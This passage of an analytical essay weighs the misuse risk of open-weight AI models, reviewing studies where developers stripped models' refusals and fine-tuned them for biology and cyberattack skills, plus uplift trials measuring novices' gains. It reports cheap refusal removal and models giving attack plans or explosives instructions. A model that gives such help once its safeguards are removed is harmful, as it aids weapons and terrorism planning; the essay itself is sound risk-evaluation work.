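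The modified version differed from the released one almost entirely in its willingness to answer. The researchers found that the released version had the same abilities and would reveal them if someone worked hard enough to get around its refusals. The extra training on virology papers made no appreciable difference to the modified version's accuracy or capability, so participants had a domain-trained version that performed like a refusal-removed one, and the equivalent of the 6 points was roughly zero. But that training cost only about $20, so the result is weak evidence of what a serious effort could achieve. Removing the refusals cost $200, compared with an estimated $3 million to $6 million in rented computing to train the original.

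The experiment has a serious gap because no group had only a search engine. Every participant could use the web and both models, so there is no way to tell how far they would have got without the models. The researchers drew up their checklist from online resources and scientific papers, so they knew the information was available elsewhere. The contrast between the two versions is also a weak finding. Participants asked only openly malicious questions, a deliberate choice to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and this almost guaranteed that one version would refuse while the other answered.

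Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection about the internet and replied that they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere. They argued that a model explains difficult material to non-experts, saves them from searching through many pages and helps them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." This is reasonable, and Chan and colleagues describe the same mechanism. But it is a claim about uplift over search, which the experiment could not measure.

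The study is now mainly of historical interest. It showed early and at little expense that others can remove a model's refusals once its weights are released, which few people now dispute. Its larger conclusion was that releasing future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however well developers had safeguarded those models, but this was extrapolated from a model that was often wrong. The researchers wanted developers who release weights to carry insurance against catastrophic harm and to be liable for it regardless of who had modified the model. The Stanford brief of the same year opposed such liability.

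### A terrorist attack examined in advance

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. In October 2026 the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Antonia Juelich and others. It considers how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It also describes two hypothetical attacks and makes nine falsifiable predictions.

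Casper told Pazzanese that an attack counts as major if it kills or badly injures over 50 people, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Some recent AI laws use similar thresholds. He expects a very large attack of this kind will probably involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

In the forecast, the only leading models considered unlikely culprits are closed ones with good safeguards. It doesn't rank open models as likelier culprits than closed ones in general, but it implies that an open-weight model belongs with the badly protected ones, whatever safety training it had on release. That implication is the central claim of the case against testing only released versions.

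The comparison with closed models depends on how well companies guard them. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes a November report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. If closed models will do this, an open model with its refusals removed adds less than it would if they reliably refused. The companies can still correct their models and close accounts, so the open model's advantage may grow again. Getting a viable plan from a model also doesn't prove uplift, because the same person might have found one with a search engine.

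### Defenders, and the shortage of skilled attackers

Supporters of open release reply that defenders can modify models too. A bank can train one to recognise fraud, and a security team can remove refusals that hinder tests of its own network. Chan and colleagues accept that cheap fine-tuning could improve the automated search for software flaws, and that nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more as models improve.

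They are more pessimistic about attacks by small groups, which states deter mainly by identifying and punishing the culprits. States often can't identify the culprits because no sensors were in the right place, and they can't punish culprits who are in another country. A better-trained model solves neither problem. This is a good argument about deterrence, but it doesn't cover protective work that better models plainly could help with, such as repairing software before anyone attacks it.

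The gains to defenders should also be compared with what they could do without the open release. A security team at a large bank can usually get a closed model, and perhaps permission to use it for sensitive work, so an open release may add little. A criminal banned from closed services gains much more. But a small hospital that can't afford a closed service, or can't send its records to one, may have no way to get this kind of help without an open model. The balance will differ by type of misuse, and it is likely to be better for defenders in computer security than in biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a software update.

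Another reply is that very few attackers have the skill to exploit a modified model. Research on terrorism offers some support for this. CTC Sentinel's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds that many predicted threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects extremists to use AI opportunistically, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important uses.

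But a ready-made model with its refusals removed is cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, even if it isn't always reliable. One skilled person can modify a model that many unskilled people then misuse. Terrorist groups have also adopted AI faster than the reply suggests. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich in interviews in 2025 and 2026 that they had begun using AI years earlier. This is evidence of interest and some competence, but a group that uses AI in its daily operations may still be far from making a biological weapon.

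Few people have the skills to make weapons of that kind, which can be a reason for concern as well as comfort. Peppin and colleagues are reassured by the estimate that about 30,000 people have the relevant laboratory skills. Gopal and colleagues cite the same number but worry that AI will help people outside that group. Because the group is so small, a model that gave even a small fraction of everyone else the same ability could multiply the number of people who have it.

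*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives rough estimates of this using a simple model based on historical cases and expert judgement. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on the assumed severity. The 10-point increase is also an assumption, and no experiment has shown that a modified open model provides it. The calculation does establish that the marginal risk can be large even if few attackers have the skill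 today.

Some people accept all this but would still wait for evidence of harm before restricting anything. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that campaigning for action in advance makes sense only when waiting for the first warning incident would be too late, and that criminal hacking with open models doesn't meet this condition. That seems right for hacking, since smaller break-ins would probably come before a catastrophic one and give defenders time to respond. Waiting is harder to justify for an epidemic, because the first successful attack could itself be the catastrophe.

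## Does fine-tuning add skill or only willingness?

In the invented yeast test, removing the model's refusals added 18 points and training it on the subject added 6. Few real figures of this kind exist. Gopal and colleagues spent only about $20 on extra training, but OpenAI made a far more serious attempt before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed public test of its kind, in which OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

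To assess absolute risk before the release, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level that the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, towards creating a known biological threat. To assess marginal risk, OpenAI asked whether the modified model would be more capable than the open models that people could already download.

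### The assumed attacker and the comparisons

The researchers imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has the systems to train a large model, can gather specialist material and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can do a lot of further training but can't build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. Very few people who download open models fit that description. The researchers also used OpenAI's best training methods, which an outsider might not have, and they noted that assembling some of the biology material took more expertise than a novice would have.

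The assumed attacker's seven-figure budget is similar in scale to the developer's own training costs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost $4.2 million at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour. The attacker presumably lacks the expertise, and the money for the failed experiments that come before a successful run.

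OpenAI made a version of gpt-oss-120b with its refusals removed, which declined almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on general tests. For biology, it made another version without refusals and trained it on specialist material and on searching the web. For cybersecurity, it trained a version to solve security puzzles using a browser and a command line. OpenAI did not release any of these versions. It did not try to train the model for AI research, the third kind of risk that its framework tracks, because the model was far from the threshold and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

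The main closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High. In the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone might get from a closed service by evading its safeguards. The open models were DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. To see how an open model would do with web access, the researchers also tested a research product from the search company Perplexity that was apparently built on DeepSeek R1.

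### Biology: better scores, but still below experts at finding errors

OpenAI relied mainly on four sets of questions, most of them harmless proxies for the skills an attacker would need. In the table, a "strong" expert is one who scored at the 80th percentile of the group.

| Test | Task | Expert scores | Biology-trained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write detailed answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
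| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is obscure outside the field | 63% for a strong expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix a faulty version of a published laboratory procedure | 42% for the median expert; 54% for the bar OpenAI used | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in unpublished procedures from experts' own laboratories | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

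Scores rose substantially on many of the tests during training, but the biology-trained version beat o3 on only one of the four, tacit knowledge, and by a single point. That lead is doubtful because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final copy of the model, and o3 scores higher on that test too in the model card, which covers the final release.

The biology-trained version's lead over other open models was also small. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA, and the researchers could not distinguish it from any of the three other models on the long-form questions. It had a clear lead only on TroubleshootingBench, but the original gpt-oss-120b had a clear lead there too, so the malicious training can't explain it.

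SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that had taken part in the Llama 2 experiment, helped run four further tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss-120b matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also set the modified model longer design tasks and questioned it by hand, and found it less reliable than o3 and shallower in its answers. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for this part of the study. OpenAI compared them itself and found both competitive with the modified model, so DeepSeek R1 was no longer the strongest open rival to measure its lead against.

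The models did well when they had to recall facts or choose from a list of answers. On another multiple-choice test, about problems in virology experiments, every model beat the average human score of 40%. They did worse when they had to work out for themselves why a particular procedure had failed.

The researchers had noticed this weakness in early runs and created many practice examples aimed at it, but the modified model still fell short of the experts. This is probably the study's most direct evidence about skill, because a capable team tried to teach the model one specific ability and didn't get it to expert level. The result doesn't show that the training taught the model nothing, or that a team with better examples would also have failed.

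### Where the biology gain came from

Wallace and colleagues first attribute the biology gain partly to the loss of refusals and partly to greater capability in biology. Later, when explaining why the cybersecurity training did so little, they say that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. They don't put a number on either, so there is no real equivalent of the split between 18 and 6, but the results for individual tests give some idea of how much each contributed.

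Only the long-form questions drew many refusals from the released version, which scored zero on them because it wouldn't answer. Removing the refusals let it use knowledge it already had, so much of the gain on those questions, the most dramatic in the study, came from willingness. The other three tests are worded harmlessly and the released version answered them, so removing its refusals can't have made much difference there. Better use of the web probably explains a good part of the gains on those tests, and extra skill in biology some of the rest.

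Harmless tests also tend to understate how much the loss of refusals matters, because an attacker's real requests would be much more likely than the test requests to trigger refusals.

How much browsing contributes to a model's score matters a great deal for the comparison with a search engine. A model that browses sends queries to a search engine, reads the pages and uses them to write an answer. A higher score with browsing is a gain over the same model without the web, but not necessarily over a person with the web, who could have found the same pages. The model's advantage over that person depends on whether it searches better than they would. A novice who doesn't know the right terms might benefit a lot, and a specialist hardly at all. The study didn't measure this benefit, because the experts and the models each took the tests alone.

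The released model could also browse the web already. OpenAI's training made it better at browsing, but a person who connects the released model to the web gets some of the same benefit without modifying it.

In biology, then, fine-tuning added willingness, better retrieval and some skill, with skill apparently the smallest gain. That supports the view that a released model already contains most of what a modified version can offer. This is only partly reassuring, because if most of the capability is there at release, an attacker doesn't need to spend a seven-figure sum on fine-tuning. A cheap copy with refusals removed, downloaded from a public website, will do nearly as well.

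### Cybersecurity: almost no gain

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The model trained on 264 puzzles that were at school or university level or had no assigned level, and the researchers kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They also used five simulated computer networks, in which the model had to plan and carry out a multi-step attack. There were no human scores, but the researchers expected a security professional could solve all the networks and most of the puzzles.

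The trained version did slightly better than the original on the professional puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. It remained below o3, by 3 points in the model card. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. The paper implies that some attempts with hints succeeded, but the model card reports that no model solved any network even with hints.

Browsing and the removal of refusals had raised the biology scores, but they did little for the cybersecurity scores. The original model had never refused a cybersecurity task, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of cases, and it found something helpful in only 4%.

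That left skill, but most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, made poor use of the hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. More security knowledge would not fix those problems. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b extensively in these general skills, so training on a few hundred more puzzles could add little.

The researchers tried several other ways to improve the score, and none added more than four points. They also estimated how far an attacker could get by simply trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

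1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 10%, it takes 14 attempts to pass 75%. But a model that has failed once is likely to fail again in the same way. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this by replacing *k* with *k*^α. With α below 1, each extra attempt adds less than the one before. If α were 0.5, the same model would need about 173 attempts. They fitted the formula to the real scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional puzzles. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own computers, but would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

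### How much weight the results can bear

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small but warned that a series of small steps could add up to a large one. In their original abstract, they wrote that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. The 2026 version for ICLR, a machine learning conference, has the same title, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, but its abstract omits this statement and describes the net new harm from the release as "limited".

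Several of the study's limits suggest that a determined attacker could do better than OpenAI did. The training material was fairly small and patchy. For example, it included many cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws. The tools were basic, and other researchers had got better results by having one model divide the work among several. OpenAI had also filtered some biological material out of the model's pretraining data and did not try putting it back.

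The treatment of the rival models has the opposite effect. OpenAI didn't fine-tune them, so it compared its own domain-trained version with other companies' models more or less as released. In the yeast example, this kind of comparison gave a gap of 8 points, against 1 when both models had the same modification. This made gpt-oss-120b look more capable relative to its rivals than an equal comparison would have. Its lead was still small, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little. But leaving the rivals untuned also means that the study underestimated what people could already do with open models, which should trouble anyone worried about absolute risk.

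Small differences in score are hard to interpret because some of the margins of error were several points wide. Equal scores also need not mean equal risk, because models differ in how easy they are to run and modify, which the researchers acknowledge they ignored. Gpt-oss-120b fits on a single high-end processor, whereas DeepSeek R1 is more than five times its size. A model that is no more capable than its rivals but much cheaper to use could still raise the result of the expected harm formula by increasing the number of people able to attempt harm.

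### METR's review, and the case it left out

OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its methods before the release. One of them was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR published its own account in October 2025. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, but METR counts eight.

The review improved the study. An earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. One of METR's recommendations also led to the practice examples on finding errors in procedures. ProtocolQA mattered so much to METR because o3 had already beaten the expert scores on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using at the time. If o3 had beaten this one too, there would have been little reason left to rate it below High.

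METR had less success learning where "High" begins. It asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them. Outsiders can check that the modified model scored below experts on particular tests, but not how OpenAI got from those scores to its verdict. This weakens the finding on absolute risk more than the finding on marginal risk, because the latter depends on comparisons with other models that anyone can download.

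The terms of the review were also narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reports changing none of its conclusions but removing a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request.

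Perhaps the most important omission, described in a footnote in METR's account, is the case where a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss-120b heavily for its own legitimate research and then releases the weights. METR was not asked to consider whether the resulting model would be dangerous, because such a company could have more resources than the attacker in OpenAI's scenario.

This doesn't seem far-fetched. Companies often adapt open models, and many publish the results. The start-up might have years of its own experimental records, the sort of material OpenAI's researchers had little of. It would not intend harm and might leave the model's refusals in place, but someone else could then remove them cheaply and have a domain-trained model without paying for that training. Wallace and colleagues mention that training for harmless purposes could produce dangerous skill as a by-product, but the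 attacker they simulated has to do all the work alone.

### Better models since, and the tests developers have run on them

The cybersecurity result has become outdated fastest. Poor planning and clumsy tool use limited gpt-oss-120b, and developers have worked hard to improve both since 2025 for ordinary commercial reasons.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, OpenAI reported 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), published in July with the American company's first open-weight model, lists six open models with scores from 70.7% (Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra) to 80.6%. In December, Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo with results from its own, harder software test. Nemotron solved 4.1% of the tasks, compared with 65.4% for Ergo and 58.6% for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies run these tests differently, so small gaps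 mean little, but this one is very large. Nemotron did somewhat better than gpt-oss-120b on the older test, yet it could do almost none of the work that the best open models now do routinely.

Open models are still well behind closed ones on the longest tasks. On Amazon's hardest set, Ergo scored 20.5% and Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. None of these tests measures skill at carrying out attacks. Wallace and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that the best models were well below expert attackers, but by April 2026 that was no longer true of closed models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance.

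If skill of this kind comes mostly from general training, a later open model may have it without any malicious fine-tuning, and an attacker would only need to make the model willing to use it. OpenAI's finding that extra cybersecurity training added little to gpt-oss-120b would then give no reassurance about its successors.

The clearest later example of a developer testing its own models comes from Thinking Machines, which fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests. It then tested their knowledge and skills in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found that the modified versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release, and one of them, FAR.AI, focused on weapons and cybersecurity.

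This test is narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes versions of Inkling that had lost their refusals, but none that it had also trained to be better at biology or hacking. It therefore measured what Inkling could already do, not how much a skilled group could add. OpenAI's results suggest that the gain might be modest, but they come from a weaker model, and the company's own account gives reasons to think that others could do better. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service, so it would be unusually well placed to measure how much training can add.

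Other developers have announced less. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (October 2026) reports extra safety training and "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". Meta said the model met the release thresholds in the company's own framework and that a full evaluation report would follow. The announcement invites developers to customise the model but mentions no test of a modified version.

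## Do people with a model do better than people with a search engine?

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b could not measure how much a person gains from using a model. An uplift trial measures this directly. Researchers recruit volunteers, divide them at random into two groups and give everyone the same task and time limit. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use a model. Judges score the work without knowing which group it came from, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores.

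Random assignment stops the keener or more able volunteers from all ending up in one group. Researchers also have to block the AI-written answers in search results. The hardest decision is what to score. Researchers can mark answers to questions, written plans or things volunteers have made in a laboratory, and the choice greatly affects the result.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence that models help less than many people feared comes from Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five laboratory tasks in daily four-hour sessions. The three core tasks together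 modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease.

Participants had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory. They knew the goal of each task but had no instructions, so they had to work out which materials to request and what to do with them. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

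Four of the 77 people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result makes a dramatic effect unlikely but does little to rule out a moderate one.

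The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest advantage was in keeping a cell culture alive, which 68.8% of the model group managed, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, but among people who attended nearly every session it was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them the model group had a higher completion rate.

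Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that having a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a reduced chance of success, although some gain is much more likely than none. They chose this analysis after the trial, which is a reason to treat it cautiously.

Most forecasters had expected a bigger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. Virologists were the least accurate, with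 30% and 40%, mostly because they greatly overestimated how well novices would cope in a laboratory. They expected a model to improve the success rate by only about a third.

After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, they raised the estimate to 0.7%. But their median prediction for the model group's success rate was only 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had just overestimated the models, so they may have overcorrected.

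A much smaller laboratory study points towards a gain. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a three-day task with bacteria. None had worked in a biology laboratory. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about one time in four. Staff helped people who got stuck. The researchers call the study a pilot and don't claim to have measured the size of the effect. They learned more from watching people work. For example, the output of an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly included instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

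### A much larger gain at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked novices to solve difficult biology problems at a computer. Ten people without a science background spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, using models for some and only the internet for others. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

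The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was just over 17% with models and about 5% without, a ratio of roughly 3.5. The gain is large and appeared on seven of the eight sets of problems. Experts with internet access also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

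In the one set that showed no gain, participants received the key scientific paper at the start. Those without models scored 0.58 and those with models scored 0.53, a difference too small to show which group did better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed the need to search, and so removed most of the model's advantage. If so, much of a model's benefit to novices comes from helping them find the right source. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to answer.

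Elsewhere, nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, so a version with refusals removed would probably have raised their scores very little. On many of the problems, the models did better alone than novices did using them. The novices sometimes failed to get correct answers from the models or didn't trust the ones they got.

### Why both results can be true

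Participants in the computer study only had to give the right answer, while those in the laboratory study also had to understand it, choose the materials, carry out the work and notice when it was going wrong. A model that helps greatly with finding the answer can still make little difference to the final result, as the bottleneck argument predicts.

Some of what the laboratory novices needed to know is hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. It is easier to learn what healthy cells look like, or how to handle a sample without contaminating it, by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

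But tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation, because the models' advice was often wrong. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published by SecureBio in November 2026, analysed what Active Site's participants had asked and what the models had replied. The analysis, done with the research organisation RAND, found errors such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA for a task. Hong and colleagues had seen the consequences during the trial, when people with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

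The laboratory result is less reassuring than it first appears, because the novices failed partly due to wrong advice, which developers can correct. If they had lacked only manual skill, better models might not change much. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same work. A repeat of the trial might still not find a large gain, since novices would have to do the manual work themselves, but a result from the summer of 2025 is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

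Novices also made limited use of the models. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. But heavier users were no more successful at the cell culture task, so encouraging people to use the models more might not have helped.

### Plans that nobody carries out

Several developers have tested people on planning an attack, which is closer to what an attacker would do than answering questions and, unlike laboratory work, doesn't require anyone to make anything. In an early trial of this kind, RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without models from 2023 and found no significant difference between their plans.

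Amazon researchers ran a far larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. One group had only a search engine. Another had a model that Amazon had not yet released. A third wrote a plan with the search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The researchers could therefore test whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one. Specialists then scored each plan without knowing whether a model had contributed.

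The researchers counted a gain as "material uplift" only if, on at least one measure, it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. A gain that fell short of the standard could still be real, especially because each group had only about 45 people per field.

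The chemical plans of people who had a model were not materially better in their science than those of people who had only a search engine. Specialists judged the scientific instruction in 69% of the model-assisted plans to be at expert level or better, which would look like strong evidence of danger without the search-only group for comparison.

After the trial, Amazon updated its content filters and trained the model not to give the kind of help that had made a difference. When the researchers tested the model again, it no longer exceeded the threshold. Users of an open-weight model could fine-tune away such training and run the model without the filters.

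Trials with better-qualified people have found clearer gains. In April 2026, Anthropic published one such trial in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model. Biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult virology task. The marking scheme listed 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Six people had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview with its refusals removed.

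The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better procedures than the internet-only group. They averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. Nobody wrote a procedure that would have worked, and the best contained two critical errors. The groups were small and the conditions varied. In a previous trial, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, perhaps because they could spread the work over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors without a biologist, so the people in this trial seem to have added little to what the model could write by itself.

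In June, Anthropic reported similar exercises with Claude Mythos 5, again mostly using a version with refusals removed. In chemistry, non-specialists with the model did significantly better than a group with only the internet. In biology, five teams of three wrote plans for imaginary catastrophes, and every plan had critical gaps. In another exercise, six pairs designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each pair had a biologist and someone skilled in using language models. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist did better than all three pairs with a plant disease specialist.

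Every pair in the crop exercise had the model, so the result does not measure uplift over search. It does suggest that a model can make up for missing specialist knowledge when someone on the team knows how to use it well. Active Site's novices had only four hours of training with language models, and an attacker with months to practise might get considerably more out of the same model.

These planning exercises are all limited because specialists had to judge whether a plan would work without anyone trying it. They also mostly concern closed models. But if open models stay six to twelve months behind closed ones, people will be able to download models as capable as Mythos Preview, and remove their refusals, by about April 2027.

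### Answers compared with an automated search

Trials with volunteers are slow, so some researchers have tried to compare models with search engines without using volunteers. In its 2026 pilot, Tech Against Terrorism put single questions to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 replies. For each question, software ran the equivalent web searches and assembled what a competent person could have found in a similar amount of time. The graders then compared the models' replies with the search findings.

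On questions about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the search results. Nine produced detailed and technically accurate instructions, including some for making explosives. These results contradict the claim that models only repeat what anyone could look up. The test may have understated the models' advantage over search, because software can search more thoroughly than a novice would.

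A model needed only one answer to qualify, though, so a model that went beyond the search results once counts the same as one that did so every time. More questions would probably have led to more models qualifying. The testers asked each question without following up, so the pilot didn't measure the help people get from going back and forth with a model. It also didn't require anyone to use the answers. Amazon's chemistry result shows that expert-level text doesn't always leave people with a better plan, and Active Site's trial shows how much can go wrong after the planning stage.

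The pilot also included two models with their safeguards deliberately removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. These rates are good evidence of how readily the models comply, but not of the quality of their answers.

### The trial that would measure fine-tuning

None of the trials with a search-only group gave people a model that someone had trained for the task.

| Study | Search-only group? | Version of the model |
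|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | No | Open model, released and domain-trained |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Yes | Closed model, as released |
| Hong and colleagues | Yes | Closed models, safety filters off |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Mostly closed models, as released |
| Gupta and colleagues | Yes | General-purpose model before release |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Yes | Closed model, refusals removed |

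The studies therefore give some evidence of what a general model adds to a search engine, and a little of what it adds once it stops refusing. They don't show how much more capable a skilled group could make the model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", and mention newer AI systems built for biology that make fewer of the errors that held their participants back.

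No published trial has measured how much domain training adds for the people using a model. A trial with four groups could. Everyone would be able to search the web and would work on the same harmless problem, such as finding out why a yeast culture has stopped growing. The first group would have no model, the second would have an open-weight model as released, the third would have that model with its refusals removed, and the fourth would have it with its refusals removed and further training on yeast. Comparing the first two groups would show what the released model adds to search, and comparing the last two would show what domain training adds. Because the extra training would cover only yeast, the researchers would not have to create a dangerous model.

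Choosing the task would be difficult. A released model is unlikely to refuse questions about yeast, so removing its refusals might appear to make no difference. The researchers could word some questions to resemble dangerous ones, as in the invented yeast test, or they could measure refusals separately and use the volunteers only to measure skill.

Based on their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues also advise that the task must remain safe even if people do it badly. It should have objective measures of success and separate stages, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. They want a task that very few people can complete with the internet alone, because otherwise there is little room for a model to help. But Active Site's experience suggests that if the task is so hard that almost everyone fails, the groups will look the same whatever the model adds.

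Even with a good task, the gain from domain training might be too small to detect. For a trial that counts how many people succeed, the usual approximation for the number needed in each group is:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

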